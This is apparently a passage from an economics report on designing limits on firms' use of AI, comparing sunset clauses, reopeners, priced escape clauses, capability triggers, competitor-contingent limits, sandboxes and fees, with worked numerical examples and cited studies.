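A firm that refuses a permanent ban on an AI use may accept one that it can leave. But every right to leave weakens the protection, because the firm will leave when AI turns out to be profitable, which is when the people who asked for the limit need it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out how much freedom such a promise should allow. In their model, a person wants to save but knows that next year she will be tempted to overspend and may also have a real need for the money. Nobody else can tell the need from the temptation, so she cannot write a rule that makes an exception only for real needs.

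Suppose a person's need to spend next year will be either low (θl) or high (θh), and that she will then give the future only a fraction β of the weight she gives it today. She should fix a single plan in advance if β is below θl/θh, and keep a choice between two plans if it is above. She should keep less freedom the more her later preferences will differ from her present ones, relative to how much her need can vary. Amador and colleagues also discuss spending limits for governments and for people whose consumption harms others. By the same rule, a firm that counts only half of the harm it does should keep a choice about an AI use only if good news would make the use at least twice as valuable as bad news would.

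When a person's need to spend can take many values, the best commitment device is often a minimum she must save, with freedom to choose any amount above it. The counterpart for AI is a cap. A firm might commit to letting AI answer at most a third of its letters and choose freely within that limit.

### Pricing the right to leave

In the running example, the firm learns next year whether using AI to answer letters is worth +100 or -60, with equal odds. Its workers lose 80 if it uses AI. An exit fee is a sum the firm pays if it uses AI despite the ban.

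| Arrangement | Cost to the firm | Workers' remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | 50 | 0 |
| Ban that ends once the news arrives | 0 | 40 |
| Ban with an exit fee of 50, paid to the workers | 25 | 15 |
| Ban with an exit fee of 80, paid to the workers | 40 | 0 |
| Ban with an exit fee of 80 that nobody receives | 40 | 40 |

For any fee F up to 80 paid to the workers, the firm's cost is F/2 and the workers' remaining loss is (80 − F)/2. These add up to 40, so a lower fee only moves value from the workers to the firm. But replacing the ban with a fee of 80, which amounts to the payment contract described earlier, saves the firm 10 and costs the workers nothing.

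*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed that the best contract can include a penalty payment that nobody receives, even when there are only two possible states. This corrected Amador and colleagues, who had concluded that the best contract never needs one in that case. Such a penalty is useful as a deterrent. If working AI were worth only 60 to the firm, a penalty of 80 would stop the firm from using it, so the firm would pay nothing and the workers would lose nothing. When the gain is 100, the firm uses the AI and pays the penalty, and the workers still lose 80, so a fee that compensates them is better.

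### Sunset clauses and review dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators or the parties renew it. If that date falls just after the news, the ban costs nothing to a firm that would have waited anyway, but it doesn't protect that firm's workers either. Without the ban, a firm in a race would adopt at once and its workers would certainly lose 80, so even a one-year ban halves their expected loss. *After the sunset* adds that temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. Customers who have received letters written by people for a year may keep expecting them.

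American legislators have used sunset clauses since the country's founding. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) recounts how James Madison won one for the first Congress's import tax, and how Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding because it would force legislators to reconsider the army in public. Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, when public fear often exceeds what the evidence supports. Such laws let legislators respond immediately without making the rules permanent. Renewal also gives companies a reason to be honest, since a company that exaggerates the cost of a rule will face the same legislators again.

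It is less clear that sunset clauses win over opponents. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the US Congress and estimated that a sunset clause raised the chance of passage by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent for the bills that had one. To separate cause from effect, they used the number of children each legislator had, on the strong assumption that it affects the choice of a sunset clause but not a bill's prospects in other ways. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, ran a randomised experiment in which 1,639 US adults read about proposed laws with or without an expiry date. The date did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Both studies could be right, since legislators may respond differently from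 the public, but neither shows that a firm would drop its opposition to an AI limit because the limit expires.

A sunset clause can fail if legislators renew the rule out of habit. If they renewed the ban on AI letters four times out of five, regardless of new information, it would cost the firm 40, not much less than a permanent ban. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of research on US states, reports that agencies learned how to survive their reviews, and that gains came mainly from the early rounds and depended on a credible threat of expiry. Its main estimate, that sunset laws raised income per person by about 27 per cent within ten years, is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks once the researchers drop poorly matched states.

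The opposite failure occurs when a useful rule lapses by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about cyber threats, has broad support in both parties. It still expired for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that Congress then renewed it by changing only the date. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports that in September the House approved another short extension, to 11 December 2026. Congress has therefore let the law lapse without deciding to end it and also renewed it without review.

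The draft Great American AI Act shows why it matters which part of a law expires. Its three-year limit applies to its override of state laws on AI development, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI. Developers would have to persuade Congress to renew the override, whereas if the bill's federal duties on developers expired instead, the public would have to persuade Congress to renew those duties.

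### Reopeners

A reopener obliges the parties to bargain again on an issue at a set time or after a set event. Its value depends on what the weaker side can do when talks resume. In the earlier example, a strike next year would cost the firm 100 without AI to cover the work, but only 20 with it.

| What the workers can do if the AI works | Cost to the firm | Workers' remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
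| Ask for compensation, but not strike | 0 | 40 |
| Strike, while AI covers their work | 10 | 30 |
| Strike, when the firm has promised not to use AI as cover | 40 | 0 |

The first kind is little more than a meeting, like the talks on training licences that Hollywood writers can request under their 2026 contract. The third kind gives the workers as much protection as an exit fee of 80, and the two sides do not have to agree in advance on how large the loss will be.

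In the 1957 Lion Oil case, the US Supreme Court held that a union could lawfully strike mid-contract once the reopening date had passed. The court refused to infer that a union had given up this right unless the contract expressly waived it. A union that wants a reopener on AI should therefore check that its general promise not to strike makes an exception for these talks.

The date set for reopening talks can also weaken a reopener clause. If talks reopen before anyone knows what the AI can do, the workers have to guess what they are bargaining over. If talks reopen long after the firm has installed it, the workers may already have lost their jobs or skills. Tying the reopener to an event, such as the first use of AI on customers' letters, avoids both problems, provided the firm has to give notice before that use begins.

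### Escape clauses with a price

Almost all trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a promise without abandoning the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why countries want these clauses. In its model, two countries bargain over a penalty for using the clause, then set tariffs year after year under unpredictable political pressure at home to protect their industries. A government under heavy pressure can raise a tariff, pay the penalty and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The penalty has to be low enough that governments don't leave the agreement when the pressure is severe, but high enough that they don't use the clause constantly and leave the agreement achieving little.

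Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because neither side has to treat the terms as fixed. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found support for this in the world trade system. Countries that had set up a domestic system for imposing antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization. They also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs. Kucik and Reinhardt corrected for the possibility that countries set up these systems because they already planned to join. If firms behave like governments, a usable escape clause may lead them to accept more demanding limits on AI.

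In the same system, parties tend to choose the exit that costs them least. A country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation. A country that imposes antidumping duties owes no compensation, because it is responding to alleged unfair pricing. Between 1995 and 2006, governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations, about nine times as many as under the other two kinds of temporary protection.

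Instead of paying to suspend a commitment, a firm could accept a waiting period before it can do so again. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) considers governments that know more than their partners about the pressure they face. It finds that both sides can gain from a rule that bars a country from using an escape clause again for as long as it last used it. Under such a rule, a firm that suspended its limit on AI for three months during a rush of letters would have to keep the limit for at least the next three.

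The escape clauses that AI developers wrote into their safety policies in 2025 apply when a rival is careless and require no payment. Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning implies that developers will use them often if the condition is easy to meet. A payment can make up for lost wages, but it cannot undo the release of a model that anyone can download. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, have no comparable escape clause.

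### Capability triggers

A limit with a capability trigger takes effect only when a model or use passes a set level, so the firm pays nothing until then. Winter and Bullock recommend such if-then rules to keep regulation flexible.

Tests make mistakes, however. Suppose, as in the last section, that one use in five is dangerous, whether or not it is profitable. If the test lets through a quarter of the dangerous uses and wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones, it will ban 23 per cent of uses, and about a third of those bans will fall on safe uses. But the expected cost to the firm in the running example rises only from 10 to 11.5, so the firm has little reason to demand a better test until one of its own products fails.

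Catastrophe bonds, which some governments sell as a form of insurance, use triggers that are hard to dispute. They pay out when an outside agency measures a storm or earthquake above a set strength. Jamaica's bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024, because the air pressure had not fallen far enough, and paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. The trigger was quick to measure and hard to manipulate, but it did not measure damage directly.

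AI triggers have a similar problem and also go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed the bill, legislators would have had to pass another to correct the figure. An agency could update a threshold faster, and earlier versions of SB 1047 allowed this, but legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies that the rules would never apply to them. Letting officials change a trigger protects the public better but gives firms less protection. As a compromise, the law could let an agency change the measure within set limits.

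Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that when a trigger depends on judgement, someone other than the firm should decide whether the firm has crossed a line that would stop its work.

### Limits that depend on rivals

A competitor-contingent limit costs a firm little when rivals are the obstacle to commitment, and the gain from it can fund other protections. In the earlier race with a possible loss of 40, each firm expects 15 if both adopt at once and 25 if both wait for the news. A lone firm would have no such gain to share with its workers. Suppose the agreement to wait also requires whichever firm wins the market to pay its workers a fee F if it uses AI. Each firm then expects (100 − F)/4, which is at least 15 as long as F is no more than 40. With a fee of 40, the firms are no worse off than in the race, and the expected loss of the winner's workers falls from 80 to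 20.

International treaties have used the same device and show how it can fail. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. When the United States stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect because all 44 named states must ratify it and some refuse.

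If a limit takes effect only when every rival signs, each rival has a veto. If five developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 59 per cent, but the chance that at least four sign is 92 per cent. Requiring only four signatures makes the limit much more likely to take effect, but leaves one developer free to take the market. Drafters could instead set the threshold by share of computing power, so that a small company could not block the limit but a large company's absence would count heavily.

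### Lead times and existing systems

Some limits cost a firm nothing because it could not have acted sooner. *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* (Jeon, 2024) models a firm that can pay a fixed cost for a project whose income varies randomly, but is temporarily banned from selling the product. If the project takes no time to build, the firm never invests during the ban. But if building takes time and the firm knows when the ban will end, it can start early and finish as the ban expires.

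If the rule lasts for time D and building takes time B, the firm can make its first decision at time D − B, or at once if D is no longer than B. When it can decide at once, the firm invests exactly when it would have without the rule, and its value is unchanged. Jeon calls this harmless regulation. For example, if a data centre takes two years to build and the developer has not started, an eighteen-month ban on selling its services costs the developer nothing, while a three-year ban delays the earliest sensible start by a year.

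The result depends on a fixed date. When the length of the rule and the building time are both uncertain, the rule always distorts the firm's decision and lowers its value, because the firm may finish building and then have to leave the product idle. When a government moves a deadline once, as the European Union did with its duties for high-risk AI, firms learn to treat the next one as uncertain. Projects that need no building time are an exception. With Jeon's example values, a firm with such a project is better off not knowing the rule's length if the rule is expected to last more than about 12 years, because it might end early.

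Jeon considers one firm without rivals, and acknowledges that competition could change the results significantly. The rule is also harmless to the firm only because the firm had nothing to sell yet. Society gains time, for example to write the traffic and insurance laws that driverless taxis need. If officials do not use that time, people are no safer when the rule ends.

A phase-in doesn't help a firm whose system is already running. Once the firm has paid for a system, losing it costs more than never building it would have, so legislators often exempt existing systems and regulate only new ones. This removes the most determined opponents, but it rewards firms that built before the rule and encourages others to build before it takes effect. The US Clean Air Act set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

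Exemptions for existing models are harder to design in AI because developers keep changing their models. Winter and Bullock point out that under the EU's AI Act it is often unclear whether modifying an existing model creates a new one that must meet all the requirements. If small changes ended an exemption, developers would have a reason to avoid making safety fixes. If no change ended it, an exempt model could become far more capable without ever coming under the rule. An exemption that lasts for a fixed period avoids both problems.

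### Safe harbours and sandboxes

A safe harbour protects a firm from legal penalties if it meets stated conditions. It suits firms that fear what a court or regulator may do later. Suppose the firm in the running example sees an even chance that a court will order it to pay its workers 120 if it uses AI. Its expected gain from working AI falls from 100 to 40, and its option is worth 20. The government then offers immunity to any firm that first spends 30 on retraining its workers. With immunity, the firm keeps 70 if the AI works, so its option is worth 35 and it will accept the retraining duty.

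The workers would get 30 for certain instead of an even chance of 120, so on average they would get half as much. The government would have to require spending of 60 to leave them as well off, and at that level the firm would gain only certainty. Safe harbours therefore usually fail because they require too little spending. A company that can qualify by publishing a vague plan gets immunity for almost nothing. The protection also lasts only as long as the law behind it. The cybersecurity law that lapsed twice is itself a safe harbour. It limits companies' liability for sharing data and protects that data from public records requests, but new data shared during the gaps had neither protection.

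In a sandbox, a regulator lets firms try a product on a small scale under supervision, with some rules relaxed. By Tewari's figures, the right to run a pilot can be worth almost nine-tenths of a firm's whole option, so a ban on wide use that still allows pilots may reduce the option's value very little. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox for new financial products in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found, in a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after they entered it. Some of this gain is hard to attribute to the sandbox because the regulator chose the firms, and the study measured investors' confidence rather than harm to customers.

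Small trials miss some harms, and they also share a problem that Gersen raises about temporary rules. Companies may behave differently when they know a rule is an experiment. For example, a firm that hopes for full permission will take more care with its first hundred customers than with its millionth.

### Charging for use instead of banning it

Liability for harm works like the exit fee of 80. The firm keeps its option but must pay for the damage, so it uses AI only when the gain exceeds the harm.

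Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked when a government that does not know firms' costs should charge for a harmful activity and when it should fix the amount. The answer depends on how the harm grows as the activity increases. Suppose three firms would gain 60, 100 and 200 from AI that works, and each firm's use causes 80 in harm. A fee of 80 deters the first firm but not the other two, so the total gain after harm is 140, compared with 0 under a ban and 120 with no restriction. The government can set this fee without knowing any firm's gain.

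Now suppose that one firm's use does harm of 30, but a second firm's use adds 400, because too few people would then practise the skill to keep it alive. With a fee of 80, two firms would adopt, gaining 300 in total and doing harm of 430. A fee of 150 would let in only the third firm, but the government would have to know the firms' gains to choose that fee. If the government instead auctioned a single permit, it would get the right result without knowing the exact gains, as long as the highest gain was above 30 and the second highest was no more than 400.

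Weitzman's formula covers cases between these two. Let b be the rate at which the gain from an extra use falls as use spreads, d the rate at which the harm from an extra use rises, and σ² the variance of the government's error about the gains. The advantage of a fee over a fixed limit is

σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

A fee is better than a limit when b exceeds d, and the better method's advantage grows with uncertainty. Fees therefore suit harms that add up steadily, such as lost wages, while limits suit harms with a threshold, such as the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

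Liability fails when the firm cannot pay. If the firm in the running example had only 30 to its name, a debt of 80 would work like a fee of 30. It would cost the firm 15 and leave the workers 25 short. A firm that stood to gain 60 would also go ahead, although the harm would be greater than its gain. A deposit or compulsory insurance solves this for moderate harms. Liability also requires someone to prove that AI caused the loss, so a fixed fee for each use may be easier to collect than damages.

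The other way to compensate a firm for accepting the limit is with money. Since 1985, the US Conservation Reserve Program has paid farmers a yearly rent to keep fragile land out of production, usually for 10 to 15 years. The farmer still owns the land and can plough it again when the contract ends, so the government rents the option to farm it instead of buying it permanently.

Such payments attract the firms with the least to give up. Suppose half of firms have a 90 per cent chance that AI will work for them and half have a 10 per cent chance, so a ban costs the first group 90 and the second 10. If the government offers 50 to any firm that accepts a ban, only the second group will sign, and the government will pay each of those firms 50 to prevent an expected loss to workers of 8. Inviting firms to bid for the payment would lower the price but not change who signs, so a government that wants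 to protect the most exposed workers would do better to charge the first group for using AI.

### Matching the design to the obstacle

A design that removes one reason for refusing does little about the others. For example, a sunset clause will not persuade a firm that fears its rivals, and a competitor-contingent limit will not reassure a firm that distrusts the regulator. The last column gives the condition most likely to determine whether each design works.

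| Design | Obstacle it mainly addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause or review date | Uncertainty; distrust of the regulator | A real decision on the date |
| Reopener | Shifting bargaining power | A threat that still works when talks resume |
| Escape clause | Uncertainty | A price that is neither trivial nor prohibitive |
| Capability trigger | Uncertainty | A measure that stays current and a judge other than the firm |
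| Competitor-contingent limit | Rivalry | Coverage of the main rivals without giving each a veto |
| Phase-in | Uncertainty | A fixed date no later than the time needed to build |
| Exemption for existing systems | Distrust of the regulator | A clear rule on when a changed model counts as new |
| Safe harbour | Distrust of the regulator | Conditions worth as much as the liability they replace |
| Sandbox | Uncertainty | Harms that show up in small trials |
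| Fee or liability for use | Uncertainty; shifting bargaining power | Provable use and a firm that can pay |
| Payment for accepting a limit | Uncertainty | Knowing which firms would have used AI |
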